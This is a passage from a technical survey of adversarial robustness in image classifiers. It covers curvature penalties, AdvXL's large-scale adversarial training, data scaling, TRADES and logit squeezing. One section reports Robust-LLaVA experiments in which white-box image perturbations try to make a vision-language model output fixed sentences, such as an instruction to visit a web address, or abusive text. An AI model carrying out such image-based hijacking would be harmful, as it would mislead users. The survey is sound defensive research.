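The ImageNet results, for ResNet-50s under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts, are less encouraging. "Noisy" one-step training adds random noise of up to twice ε before the step.

| Training | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.6% | 5.2% | 48.9% |
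| One step + ELLE | 41.5% | 12.4% | 42.4% |
| Noisy one step | 44.5% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Noisy one step + ELLE | 42.2% | 14.6% | 38.0% |

At 2/255, where plain one-step training did not collapse, the penalty lowered robustness. At 8/255 it prevented a collapse, but so did noise. Adding the penalty to the noise gained only 1.3 points, about the variation between runs, and lost five points on clean images.

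Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried the penalty without any adversarial images. On SVHN at 12/255, accuracy was 5.1%, compared with 32.2% when they used both the penalty and adversarial images. This suggests that some search for bad directions is hard to do without, whether for a high loss or a large forecast error. The result is still consistent with the claim that a small γ can be enough, because the bound depends on the largest bend anywhere in the range, while ELLE reduces the average bend between random points.

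Local linearity is not the only way to avoid the collapse. Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggested that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent it but is not necessary. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compared ELLE with methods that train on mathematical bounds on the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, those methods matched or beat ELLE under AutoAttack with perturbation budgets of 20/255 and above, and one of them also gave some provable robustness.

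Teymourian and colleagues went furthest in dropping the curvature penalty. *SORA* uses curvature only to set the length of the attack step, so the loss surface can stay curved as long as the attack adapts to it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255, a small ResNet trained this way reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 57.3% clean accuracy, compared with 15.5% and 49.4% for noisy one-step training.

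## Larger models and more data

Curvature penalties, new layers and better training recipes had each added a few points to ImageNet robustness. The next large gain came from ordinary adversarial training with short attacks, on a much bigger network and about a thousand times as many images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters that reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best network.

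The main obstacle was computing time. They estimated that training this network in the usual way, with full-size images and a three-step attack throughout, would have taken about 250 times as much computation as the previous best. Their method, AdvXL, took about 12 times as much as the previous best.

### Two stages of training

Most of AdvXL's training uses small images and a weak attack. A vision transformer's computation depends on the number of patches it processes. ViT-B/16, the smallest network in the study, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Shrinking the image to 112 × 112 leaves 49 patches and cuts the computation to about a quarter. The default attack in this stage is a single PGD step of 4/255, which halves the computation again compared with three steps, to roughly an eighth of the usual amount per image.

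In the second stage, the network trains on full-size ImageNet photographs against attacks of three PGD steps, each of size 4/255. The largest runs process 5.12 billion images in the first stage and only 38.4 million in the second, so fewer than 1% of the training images are full-size.

### Captions in place of labels

Images from the web usually come with a caption instead of one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. To use them, AdvXL builds on CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption match. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of a pretrained text encoder and trained only a new image encoder.

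For a batch of *n* pictures, let *u*ᵢ be the list for picture *i* and *v*ᵢ the list for its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, with the captions in the batch as the classes and the inner products, divided by τ, as the logits. The second term is the loss for the reverse task, picking the right picture for each caption. Training also adjusts τ, which sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

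Suppose a batch contains captioned pictures of a cat and a bowl of guacamole, and τ is 0.1. If the cat picture has an inner product of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, its logits are 3 and 1, and the correct caption gets a probability of 88%. An attack that changes the inner products to 0.15 and 0.25 lowers this to 27%. Training then adjusts the image encoder to raise that probability again. As in the min-max objective, the attack is untargeted.

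The choice of text encoder hardly matters. The same image network reached 62.2% or 62.3% accuracy under attack with a base-size, large or huge encoder.

### Savings that cost little robustness

Wang and colleagues tested these shortcuts on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. They measured accuracy at 4/255 under PGD-20, an untargeted attack with 20 steps of 1/255.

| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
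|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size images, one step | Three steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| **Images shrunk to 112 × 112, one step (default)** | **Three steps** | **73.0%** | **52.5%** |
| One large block of patches kept, one step | Three steps | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random quarter of patches kept, one step | Three steps | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Shrunk images, three steps | Three steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk images, one step | One step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
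| Shrunk images, one step | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images lowered robust accuracy by two points. Hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much computation but lowered it further, probably because it discards whole parts of the picture. Using three attack steps in the first stage doubled that stage's computation without making the network more robust.

The second stage raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. Most of this gain seems to come from further training on full-size images, because a second stage with only one attack step already reached 50.6%. The two extra steps raised robust accuracy by another 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

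This network did not collapse during one-step training, as it still had 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20 before the second stage began. But PGD-20 is a fairly short test, and a ten-step attack had missed a weakness in the largest XCiT. Wang and colleagues used two steps in the first stage for their largest networks and tested the finished versions with AutoAttack.

### Size, data and training length

The savings made it possible to vary the network, the dataset and the length of training. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain roughly 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned web images. ViT-L has about 304 million parameters and ViT-H about 632 million, compared with 87 million for ViT-B. The computation column is in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

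| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed in first stage | Computation | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
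| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Increasing network size soon stops improving robustness when ImageNet is the only training data. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation and added 0.2 points of robustness. With ImageNet-21K, the same move added 2.2 points, so the larger network apparently needed more varied images to justify the extra computation.

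More varied data also helps even without longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training set improved ViT-L by 1.4 points with the same number of images processed. Tripling that number added another 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet alone had given diminishing returns in early experiments.

The two biggest gains are harder to explain. ViT-H improved by 7.7 points between its last two rows, but the second run had a hundred times as much data, processed 6.5 times as many images and learned from captions as well as class labels. Wang and colleagues did not train a ViT-H for 5.12 billion images on ImageNet-21K, so their results do not show how much of that gain came from the new images. They saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

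The best architecture changed with scale too. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD-20 on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M. Swin didn't work with the small images because its last layers would have had a 3 × 3 grid of positions, smaller than its 7 × 7 attention windows.

### The ImageNet record

For the final comparison, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H and the larger ViT-g on DataComp-1B, then added a last round of 6.4 million images at 336 × 336 pixels. They tested the models with AutoAttack on the standard 5,000 test images, where the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues scores 59.6%, a little below the 62.3% it reached on 1,000 images. The table also gives accuracy under attacks that limit the change to an ℓ2 norm of 2 or an ℓ1 norm of 75, which none of these networks were trained against.

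| Network | Computation | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | Not listed | Not listed |
| ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem, tested at 320 × 320 | 1.8, plus pre-training | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together. AutoAttack changed the predicted label of about 15% of the images that ViT-g had classified correctly, compared with 24% for Swin-L. The gains were just as large under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, which is evidence that the defence does not work only against the attack used in training. ViT-H achieved most of the improvement, and ViT-g used 60% more computation to gain another 1.2 points.

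Some of AdvXL's 11.4-point lead may come from the larger test images. ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem scored 57.7% at 224 × 224 and 59.4% at 320 × 320 with the same weights. A similar gain for AdvXL would explain only a small part of its lead.

No ImageNet score higher than AdvXL's under AutoAttack at 4/255 seems to have appeared since. When Bunzel checked the public leaderboard in July 2026, it listed 30 ImageNet networks, none newer than 2024, and did not include AdvXL. The top score was 62.12%, from a Swin-L with MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a trained network to remove small deviations of its features from their average.

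Even the 62.12% may be too high. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now lists the modified network at 73.10%, after a stronger attack that approximates the gradient of the MeanSparse operator.

### Targeted attacks and budgets above 4/255

Wang and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers only at 4/255 and did not report how often an attacker can force a chosen label. No published test of these classifiers at 16/255 appears to exist.

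At 4/255, the targeted success rate is probably very low. Random-target attacks succeeded on only about 0.5% of images against older ResNets with much weaker untargeted robustness. There is little evidence at 16/255. XCiT also had a respectable score at 4/255, but its accuracy fell to about zero at 16/255.

The closest targeted tests involve language models that accept images. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) connected the AdvXL networks to a seven-billion-parameter language model and trained it to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The white-box attack computed gradients through the whole system and ran for 10,000 steps. Its goal was to make the system produce one of three fixed sentences, such as an instruction to visit a web address, for each of 25 photographs.

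All 75 attempts against the ordinary CLIP image encoder succeeded even at 2/255, while none succeeded against the AdvXL ViT-g at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. No attempts up to 4/255 succeeded against two versions of CLIP with brief adversarial training, but at 8/255, 12% succeeded against one and 2.7% against the other.

Seventy-five failed attacks are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, and the evidence is weaker because the attacks reused 25 photographs. Producing an exact sentence may also be harder than producing one wrong label, so the result does not translate directly into a score for ImageNet. As with the ImageNet ResNets, untargeted attacks, which accept any mistake, were much more effective than targeted ones. They reduced the ViT-g system's score for agreement with human-written captions from 110.4 on clean images to 76.6 at 4/255 and 47.1 at 8/255.

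Malik and colleagues also ran one white-box test at 128/255, half the pixel range. They optimised an image to make abusive sentences more likely and paired it with 1,200 prompts. The system gave 503 toxic answers with ordinary CLIP as its image encoder, 272 with the robust AdvXL ViT-H and 137 with the larger AdvXL ViT-g.

Adding CLIP, an ordinary encoder, to the robust ViT-g undid much of the protection. Under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255, the caption score fell from 93.2 to 18.1 when the language model used both encoders. The attacker could apparently attack through CLIP and leave ViT-g largely alone.

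Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training of the complete system improved robustness when it began from AdvXL. The same training lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images when it began from ordinary CLIP. They credit AdvXL's advantage to its adversarial training on captioned images, and argue that scale alone is not enough. But the networks they compared it with had trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) goes further by using adversarial images both to train CLIP and to teach a language model to follow instructions about images.

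### More data without adversarial training

Many of the largest image networks have never trained on adversarial images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It used six kinds of black-box test: random changes, two types of geometric pattern laid over the picture, inserted objects, common faults such as blur, and artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The changes had no size limit and were often plainly visible.

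Across the 36 networks, the average share of correctly classified images that a test made the network misclassify followed the line

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

The fit gives about 36% for a network trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion, a drop of about three points for each tenfold increase in data. A tenfold increase in network size goes with a drop of 13.4 points. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, however, and these two simple fits do not separate the effects of data and size.

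The quality of the data probably also matters. DINOv2, which learned from a carefully selected set of unlabelled images, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Many CLIP networks did worse than the line predicts for their training data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to noisy web captions.

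They also trained three ResNet-50s on images with geometric patterns. These networks were robust to new pattern shapes but not to new colours. Their robustness depended on the kind of change in their training images, even without an attacker adjusting each pixel.

These results concern visible changes and are almost no evidence of robustness to white-box attacks. The ordinary CLIP encoder was trained on a very large collection of web images, yet the targeted attack at 2/255 succeeded on it every time. AdvXL was also trained on web images, but against an attack on every batch.

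### The price in clean accuracy

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary networks the robust ones are compared with. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points against ordinary networks of the same architecture, which is the fairest estimate of the training method's effect. Someone choosing a classifier could also pick a different architecture, so he also compared the robust networks with published ImageNet results in general. The best ordinary classifier reached 91.0%, and the median was 82.6%.

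| Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Difference from best ordinary | Difference from median ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 30 on the leaderboard | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 |
| Average of the ten most robust | 77.9% | −13.1 | −4.7 |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | −12.2 | −3.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9% | −7.1 | +1.3 |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary ImageNet networks narrowed from 2019 to 2024. Robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best result for an ordinary network rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

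AdvXL's lead over the median ordinary network is less impressive than it looks. The published results include networks that learned from only a few examples per class, some with accuracy as low as 38.1%, and 29 of the 30 robust networks on the leaderboard used no extra training data. A better comparison would be an ordinary ViT-g trained on the same billion images for the same time, but Wang and colleagues do not report one, so it is unknown how much accuracy AdvXL gives up for its robustness.

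Their smaller experiments suggest that a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy remains. With the network and data held fixed, a stronger attack in the second stage raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Larger networks and more data raised both, so scale can compensate for the lost clean accuracy.

### What a robust network accepts as a cat

A score at 4/255 measures how a network behaves on images very close to ordinary photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently puts in a class, however strange. To sample this set on ImageNet, they used a targeted attack with no limit on ε, starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 80%.

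They then measured in how many independent directions the samples vary. If λⱼ is the variance along direction *j*, the *participation ratio* is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates, whereas three equal variances would give 3. The ratio was about 20 for real photographs of one ImageNet class and above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the images that an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted as that class. Most of the accepted images look like noise to a person.

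Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "guacamole" set extends in nearly every direction, some part of it will lie close to any photograph of a cat. In support, they found that more robust networks had lower participation ratios on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that noise had to be changed more before these networks assigned it to a given class. Samples from the most robust ImageNet networks also began to show recognisable textures and parts of objects. Yet even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for real images.

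The correlation is convincing, but the method may produce part of it. A tiny change to noise is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network changes its answer only after a larger change, which replaces more of the noise. The high ratio could therefore be a result of fragility as much as its cause. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement on CIFAR-10 starting from real photographs, and the networks ranked similarly, but this checks only the distance, not the number of dimensions.

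Their simplified geometric model also leaves a gap at ImageNet scale. It treats the accepted set as a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the *D*-dimensional image space. The average squared distance from a random image to this set is at least (*D* − *d*)/6, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives a squared distance of 37. For the average squared distance to be that small, the set would need all but about 220 of the 150,528 dimensions. The ordinary ResNet-50's true ratio of *d* to *D* may be that high, since the estimate was still rising as they added samples, but they have not shown that it is.

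Reznik and colleagues studied the same problem using human judgments. They generated pictures designed to make the four robust networks disagree, and the networks matched human choices only about half the time. Ambiguity does not explain this result, because the pictures were usually clear to people. The majority choice of nine viewers predicted the tenth viewer's answer about 86% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

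The networks did better on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree, agreeing with people 65% to 72% of the time. Many of the failures were therefore specific to the network under test, and a test that doesn't search for that network's own errors will miss them. Unlike fixed test sets, white-box attacks do search for such errors.

Among the 17 other robust networks, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and did not correlate significantly with the number of parameters, clean accuracy or accuracy under a 100-step attack. With only 17 networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The networks came from a leaderboard that did not include AdvXL, so the study does not show whether training on a billion captioned images brings a network's categories closer to those of people.

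Adversarial training constrains labels only close to the training images, so it does not directly train a classifier to match human choices farther away. Reznik and colleagues suggest using classifiers that also learn what images of each class look like. In earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted human choices better than classifiers trained only to assign labels, but nobody has yet run the same test on ImageNet.

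## Why results on small datasets may not carry over

Researchers usually test a new defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10 first, because training and attacking a network takes far less computation there than on ImageNet. A good score on these small images may be wrong, as it clearly was for logit squeezing, and a longer attack on the same dataset would then lower it. A score may also be right for small images but not hold for large ones, which may be the case with TRADES. Multi-step adversarial training, however, worked on small images and later on ImageNet.

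### Logit squeezing on MNIST

Logit squeezing penalises large logits and uses no adversarial images, so it seemed to be a defence that needed very little computation. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models with logit squeezing and with clean logit pairing, because Kannan's team had not released theirs. They ran untargeted PGD on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 76.5/255. The first attack in the table uses a step size of 2.55/255, and the other two use 50/255.

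| Training on MNIST | 40 steps, one start | 200 steps, one start | 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Running PGD with more and larger steps nearly halved the accuracy of logit squeezing under attack, and restarts removed most of the remaining accuracy. The loss surface around the images had many peaks, and for some images the attack succeeded only from some starting points. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image instead of computing them through the network, left accuracy at 54.1%. It failed on about half of the images for which PGD eventually fooled the classifier.

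On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the accuracy of logit squeezing fell from 27.0% under a ten-step attack to 1.7% under a 400-step attack with 100 restarts. The method was barely robust on small images, so it had little robustness to carry over to ImageNet.

### Adversarial logit pairing on small images

Adversarial logit pairing, which compares each image with its altered version, did better. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN at 12/255. Mosbach and colleagues measured the gain under their strongest attacks, which were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used random targets on Tiny ImageNet. Each table cell gives accuracy without pairing, then with it.

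| Dataset | ε | Half the training images adversarial | All training images adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 88.2% → 89.9% | 88.0% → 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 7.3% → 10.5% | 6.7% → 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16/255 | 9.4% → 13.5% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

Pairing helped on all three datasets when half of the training images were clean, but barely helped when all of them were adversarial. It may therefore mainly compensate for the clean images in the mixture. On Tiny ImageNet, adding pairing to fully adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 0.2. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

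Summers and Dinneen found a larger gain on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, even though they trained only on adversarial images. After 1,000 PGD steps, accuracy was 48.3% with pairing and 45.2% without. Under SPSA the gain shrank to 0.7 points (46.1% against 45.4%), which suggests that the gain under PGD came partly from pairing making the gradients less useful.

Adversarial logit pairing adds at most a few points of accuracy under attack on small datasets. A released ImageNet network trained with this method had only 0.6% accuracy under attack, but this is weak evidence that the gain fails to carry over. The gain was already small, and that network was trained without adversarial images in its cross-entropy loss.

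### TRADES on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

TRADES has a much stronger record on small images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong before any attack. Others are right but lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. The TRADES loss has one term for each group:

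$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that a permitted change to the image can cause between the classifier's probabilities for the clean and altered versions, and it doesn't use the label. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Teymourian and colleagues use β = 6 on CIFAR-10, following the original recommendation.

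Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show why a balance between accuracy and robustness may be necessary. Points lie along a line, and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly is easy to fool everywhere, because an attack can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. Increasing β shifts the preference from the first classifier to the second.

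TRADES resembles logit pairing, but its attack tries to increase the same quantity that training then reduces, the divergence between the network's predictions for the original and attacked images. This divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the attack starts from a tiny random change. Lowering confidence also reduces the penalty less than it does in logit pairing. When an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from 5, 3 and 0 to 3, 1 and 4, the divergence is 1.18. Halving every logit cuts it by about half, to 0.56, whereas the logit pairing penalty falls by three quarters. A network can still reduce the TRADES penalty by becoming less confident while the attack continues to succeed.

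At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the main TRADES network kept 56.6% accuracy after 20 PGD steps and 56.4% after 1,000. RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.1%, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The gain is real, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that some TRADES training runs produce networks that score far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, and traced the difference to gradient masking.

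In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, TRADES came within 2.3 points of the best method under the strongest attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, they could not get consistent or competitive results from it, and they left it out of their ImageNet comparison without giving scores.

One unsuccessful attempt with TRADES is weak evidence, because the method is sensitive to its settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) raised TRADES's weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, and the AutoAttack score rose by about a point, enough to return TRADES to the top of the public ranking at the time.

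TRADES also works on images of intermediate size. Zhang and colleagues used it to win a 2018 black-box competition on Tiny ImageNet, where attackers needed changes 11% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2023) lists a Tiny ImageNet comparison in which TRADES had 13.5% accuracy under attack and ordinary adversarial training had 6.8%. TRADES also had higher clean accuracy, by nearly eight points, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The leading full-ImageNet networks from Singh, Liu, Wang and their colleagues used ordinary adversarial training, so their results don't show how well TRADES works at that scale.

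### Adversarial training after the first attempt

Multi-step adversarial training did carry over to ImageNet. Its accuracy under targeted white-box attacks at 16/255 rose from 3.9% to 39.2% within a year, after changes to the hardware and the training recipe.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) avoided the full ImageNet dataset. It said adversarial training is harder on ImageNet because the classification task is itself difficult and even ordinary training takes a lot of compute. It instead merged similar classes into a few broad ones, with 118 kinds of dog combined into a single class.

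### More classes, and closer ones

A network with ten classes has to keep nine wrong logits below the right one, and a network with 1,000 classes has to do this for 999. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 helps to isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the two datasets have the same image size and the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Summers and Dinneen trained the same 18-layer ResNet adversarially on both. After 20 attack steps, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.2% to 23.6% on CIFAR-100. The attack caused errors on about 40% of the images that the CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, and about 53% for the CIFAR-100 network. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, which may explain part of the difference.

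A test on ImageNet itself found an effect in the same direction. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) trained an ordinary network and a provably robust one on random subsets of the classes, from 100 classes to all 1,000 in steps of 100. Between the smallest and largest subsets, accuracy differed by about 10 points for the ordinary network and about 30 for the robust one. Image size was the same throughout, so it cannot be the cause. The robust network's guarantees cover ℓ2 changes and come from a mathematical bound instead of PGD training, so the effect may be larger or smaller for the networks discussed here.

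Networks were also more robust with fewer classes in smaller experiments. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) merged classes in a ten-class task. Reducing the ten labels to six made little difference, but reducing them to four or two made the network much more robust. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found a similar, somewhat noisy trend on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

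The similarity of the classes probably matters as much as their number. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and suggested that learning to tell dog breeds apart may improve accuracy but reduce the change an attacker needs to make. Qin and colleagues' ImageNet results at 4/255 support this, since attacks with random targets almost never succeeded, while untargeted attacks succeeded on many images. Most of these errors must therefore be confusions with a few similar classes, and CIFAR-10 has few classes that similar.

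### More pixel values

An attacker can shift a unit's output further when the image has more values, according to the linear formula. The table shows the formula's results at ε = 4/255 for images the size of those in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the average weight is 1/28 for the MNIST-sized image.

| Values per image, *n* | Weights stay the same | Weights shrink as 1/√*n* | Weights shrink as 1/*n* |
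|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 150,528 | 84 | 6.1 | 0.44 |

If weights stayed the same size, an ImageNet classifier would be almost 200 times as vulnerable as an MNIST classifier. But units with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights, which keeps the scale of their outputs steady. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, with *n* inputs, this makes the weights shrink as 1/√*n*, so vulnerability grows as √*n*. Their result covers many kinds of untrained network, though not ResNets, and it reduces the factor of 200 to about 14.

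Training can remove the advantage that extra pixels give an attacker. Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 by copying every pixel into a 7 × 7 block. A network can give each copy 1/49 of the original pixel's weight. Its output then stays the same, and so does the most that an attacker can shift that output under the same per-pixel limit.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. With ordinary training, vulnerability grew roughly as the square root of the number of pixels. Strong enough adversarial training removed this dependence, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then about the same at every size. However, the test attack could change each pixel value by only 0.2/255, so the result may not hold at 4/255.

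Enlarging a picture adds no detail, so the team also built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which contain more detail at full size. Adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on shrunken copies, evidently because the extra detail helped the classifier more than the extra pixel values helped the attacker.

The usual budgets are another reason to doubt the dimension argument. With weights that shrink as 1/√*n*, the possible shift is 8.4 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, 1.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 6.1 on ImageNet at 4/255. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three to defend, though by this measure it should be the hardest.

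### More training images

Robust classification may need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two classes whose average images are exact opposites. Each example is its class average plus random noise.

In a hypothetical dataset, each image has 150,528 values. The class averages have a typical size of 1 at each value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A single value gives very little information about the class, but a learner that sees one example and labels new images by how closely they match it across all the values makes less than one error in 10,000.

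An attacker who can move each value by 0.5 can almost always cancel the learner's entire estimate, because after one example the best estimate of the average at each value is only about 0.1 in size. A bound proved by Schmidt and colleagues puts the expected error in this case at 46% or more for any learning method, which is close to guessing. Averaging 30 examples would bring the error under attack below 1%.

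For *d* values per image, the number of examples *n* that robust learning needs in this model satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

where *c* and *c*′ are constants. One example is enough without an attacker, so robustness multiplies the requirement by roughly √*d*. Several later analyses in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also rely on Gaussian data.

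This does not necessarily make ImageNet harder than CIFAR-10. At the same ε, √*d* is seven times as large on ImageNet, but ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images in total and only a quarter as many per class. We can't tell from a two-class model whether the total or the number per class matters.

The same paper explains that MNIST is a poor guide to other datasets because its pixels are nearly all black or white. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 restores both. In a theoretical model of data with only two pixel values, one example is again enough for a classifier that rounds its input first. Adding a similar thresholding layer to a real MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence can therefore succeed on MNIST by learning to threshold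 pixels, which does not help on photographs.

Experiments on real images support the claim that robustness requires more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 that resisted attack on almost all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images including its extra set, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

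Later CIFAR-10 results also suggest that robustness depends on the training data. RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WRN-70-16. Two trained without extra images reached 57.2% and 57.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, one trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.1%, and one trained with 50 million reached 70.7%. The last result comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which used a better image generator, so the quality of the images mattered as well as the quantity. The training recipes also differ in other ways.

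### The cost of training and testing

A convolutional network with the same layers would need about 49 times as much computation for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image as for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images, so an epoch would take roughly 1,250 times as much computation. Real ImageNet networks avoid much of this by shrinking their feature maps early, but the remaining difference limits what researchers can try.

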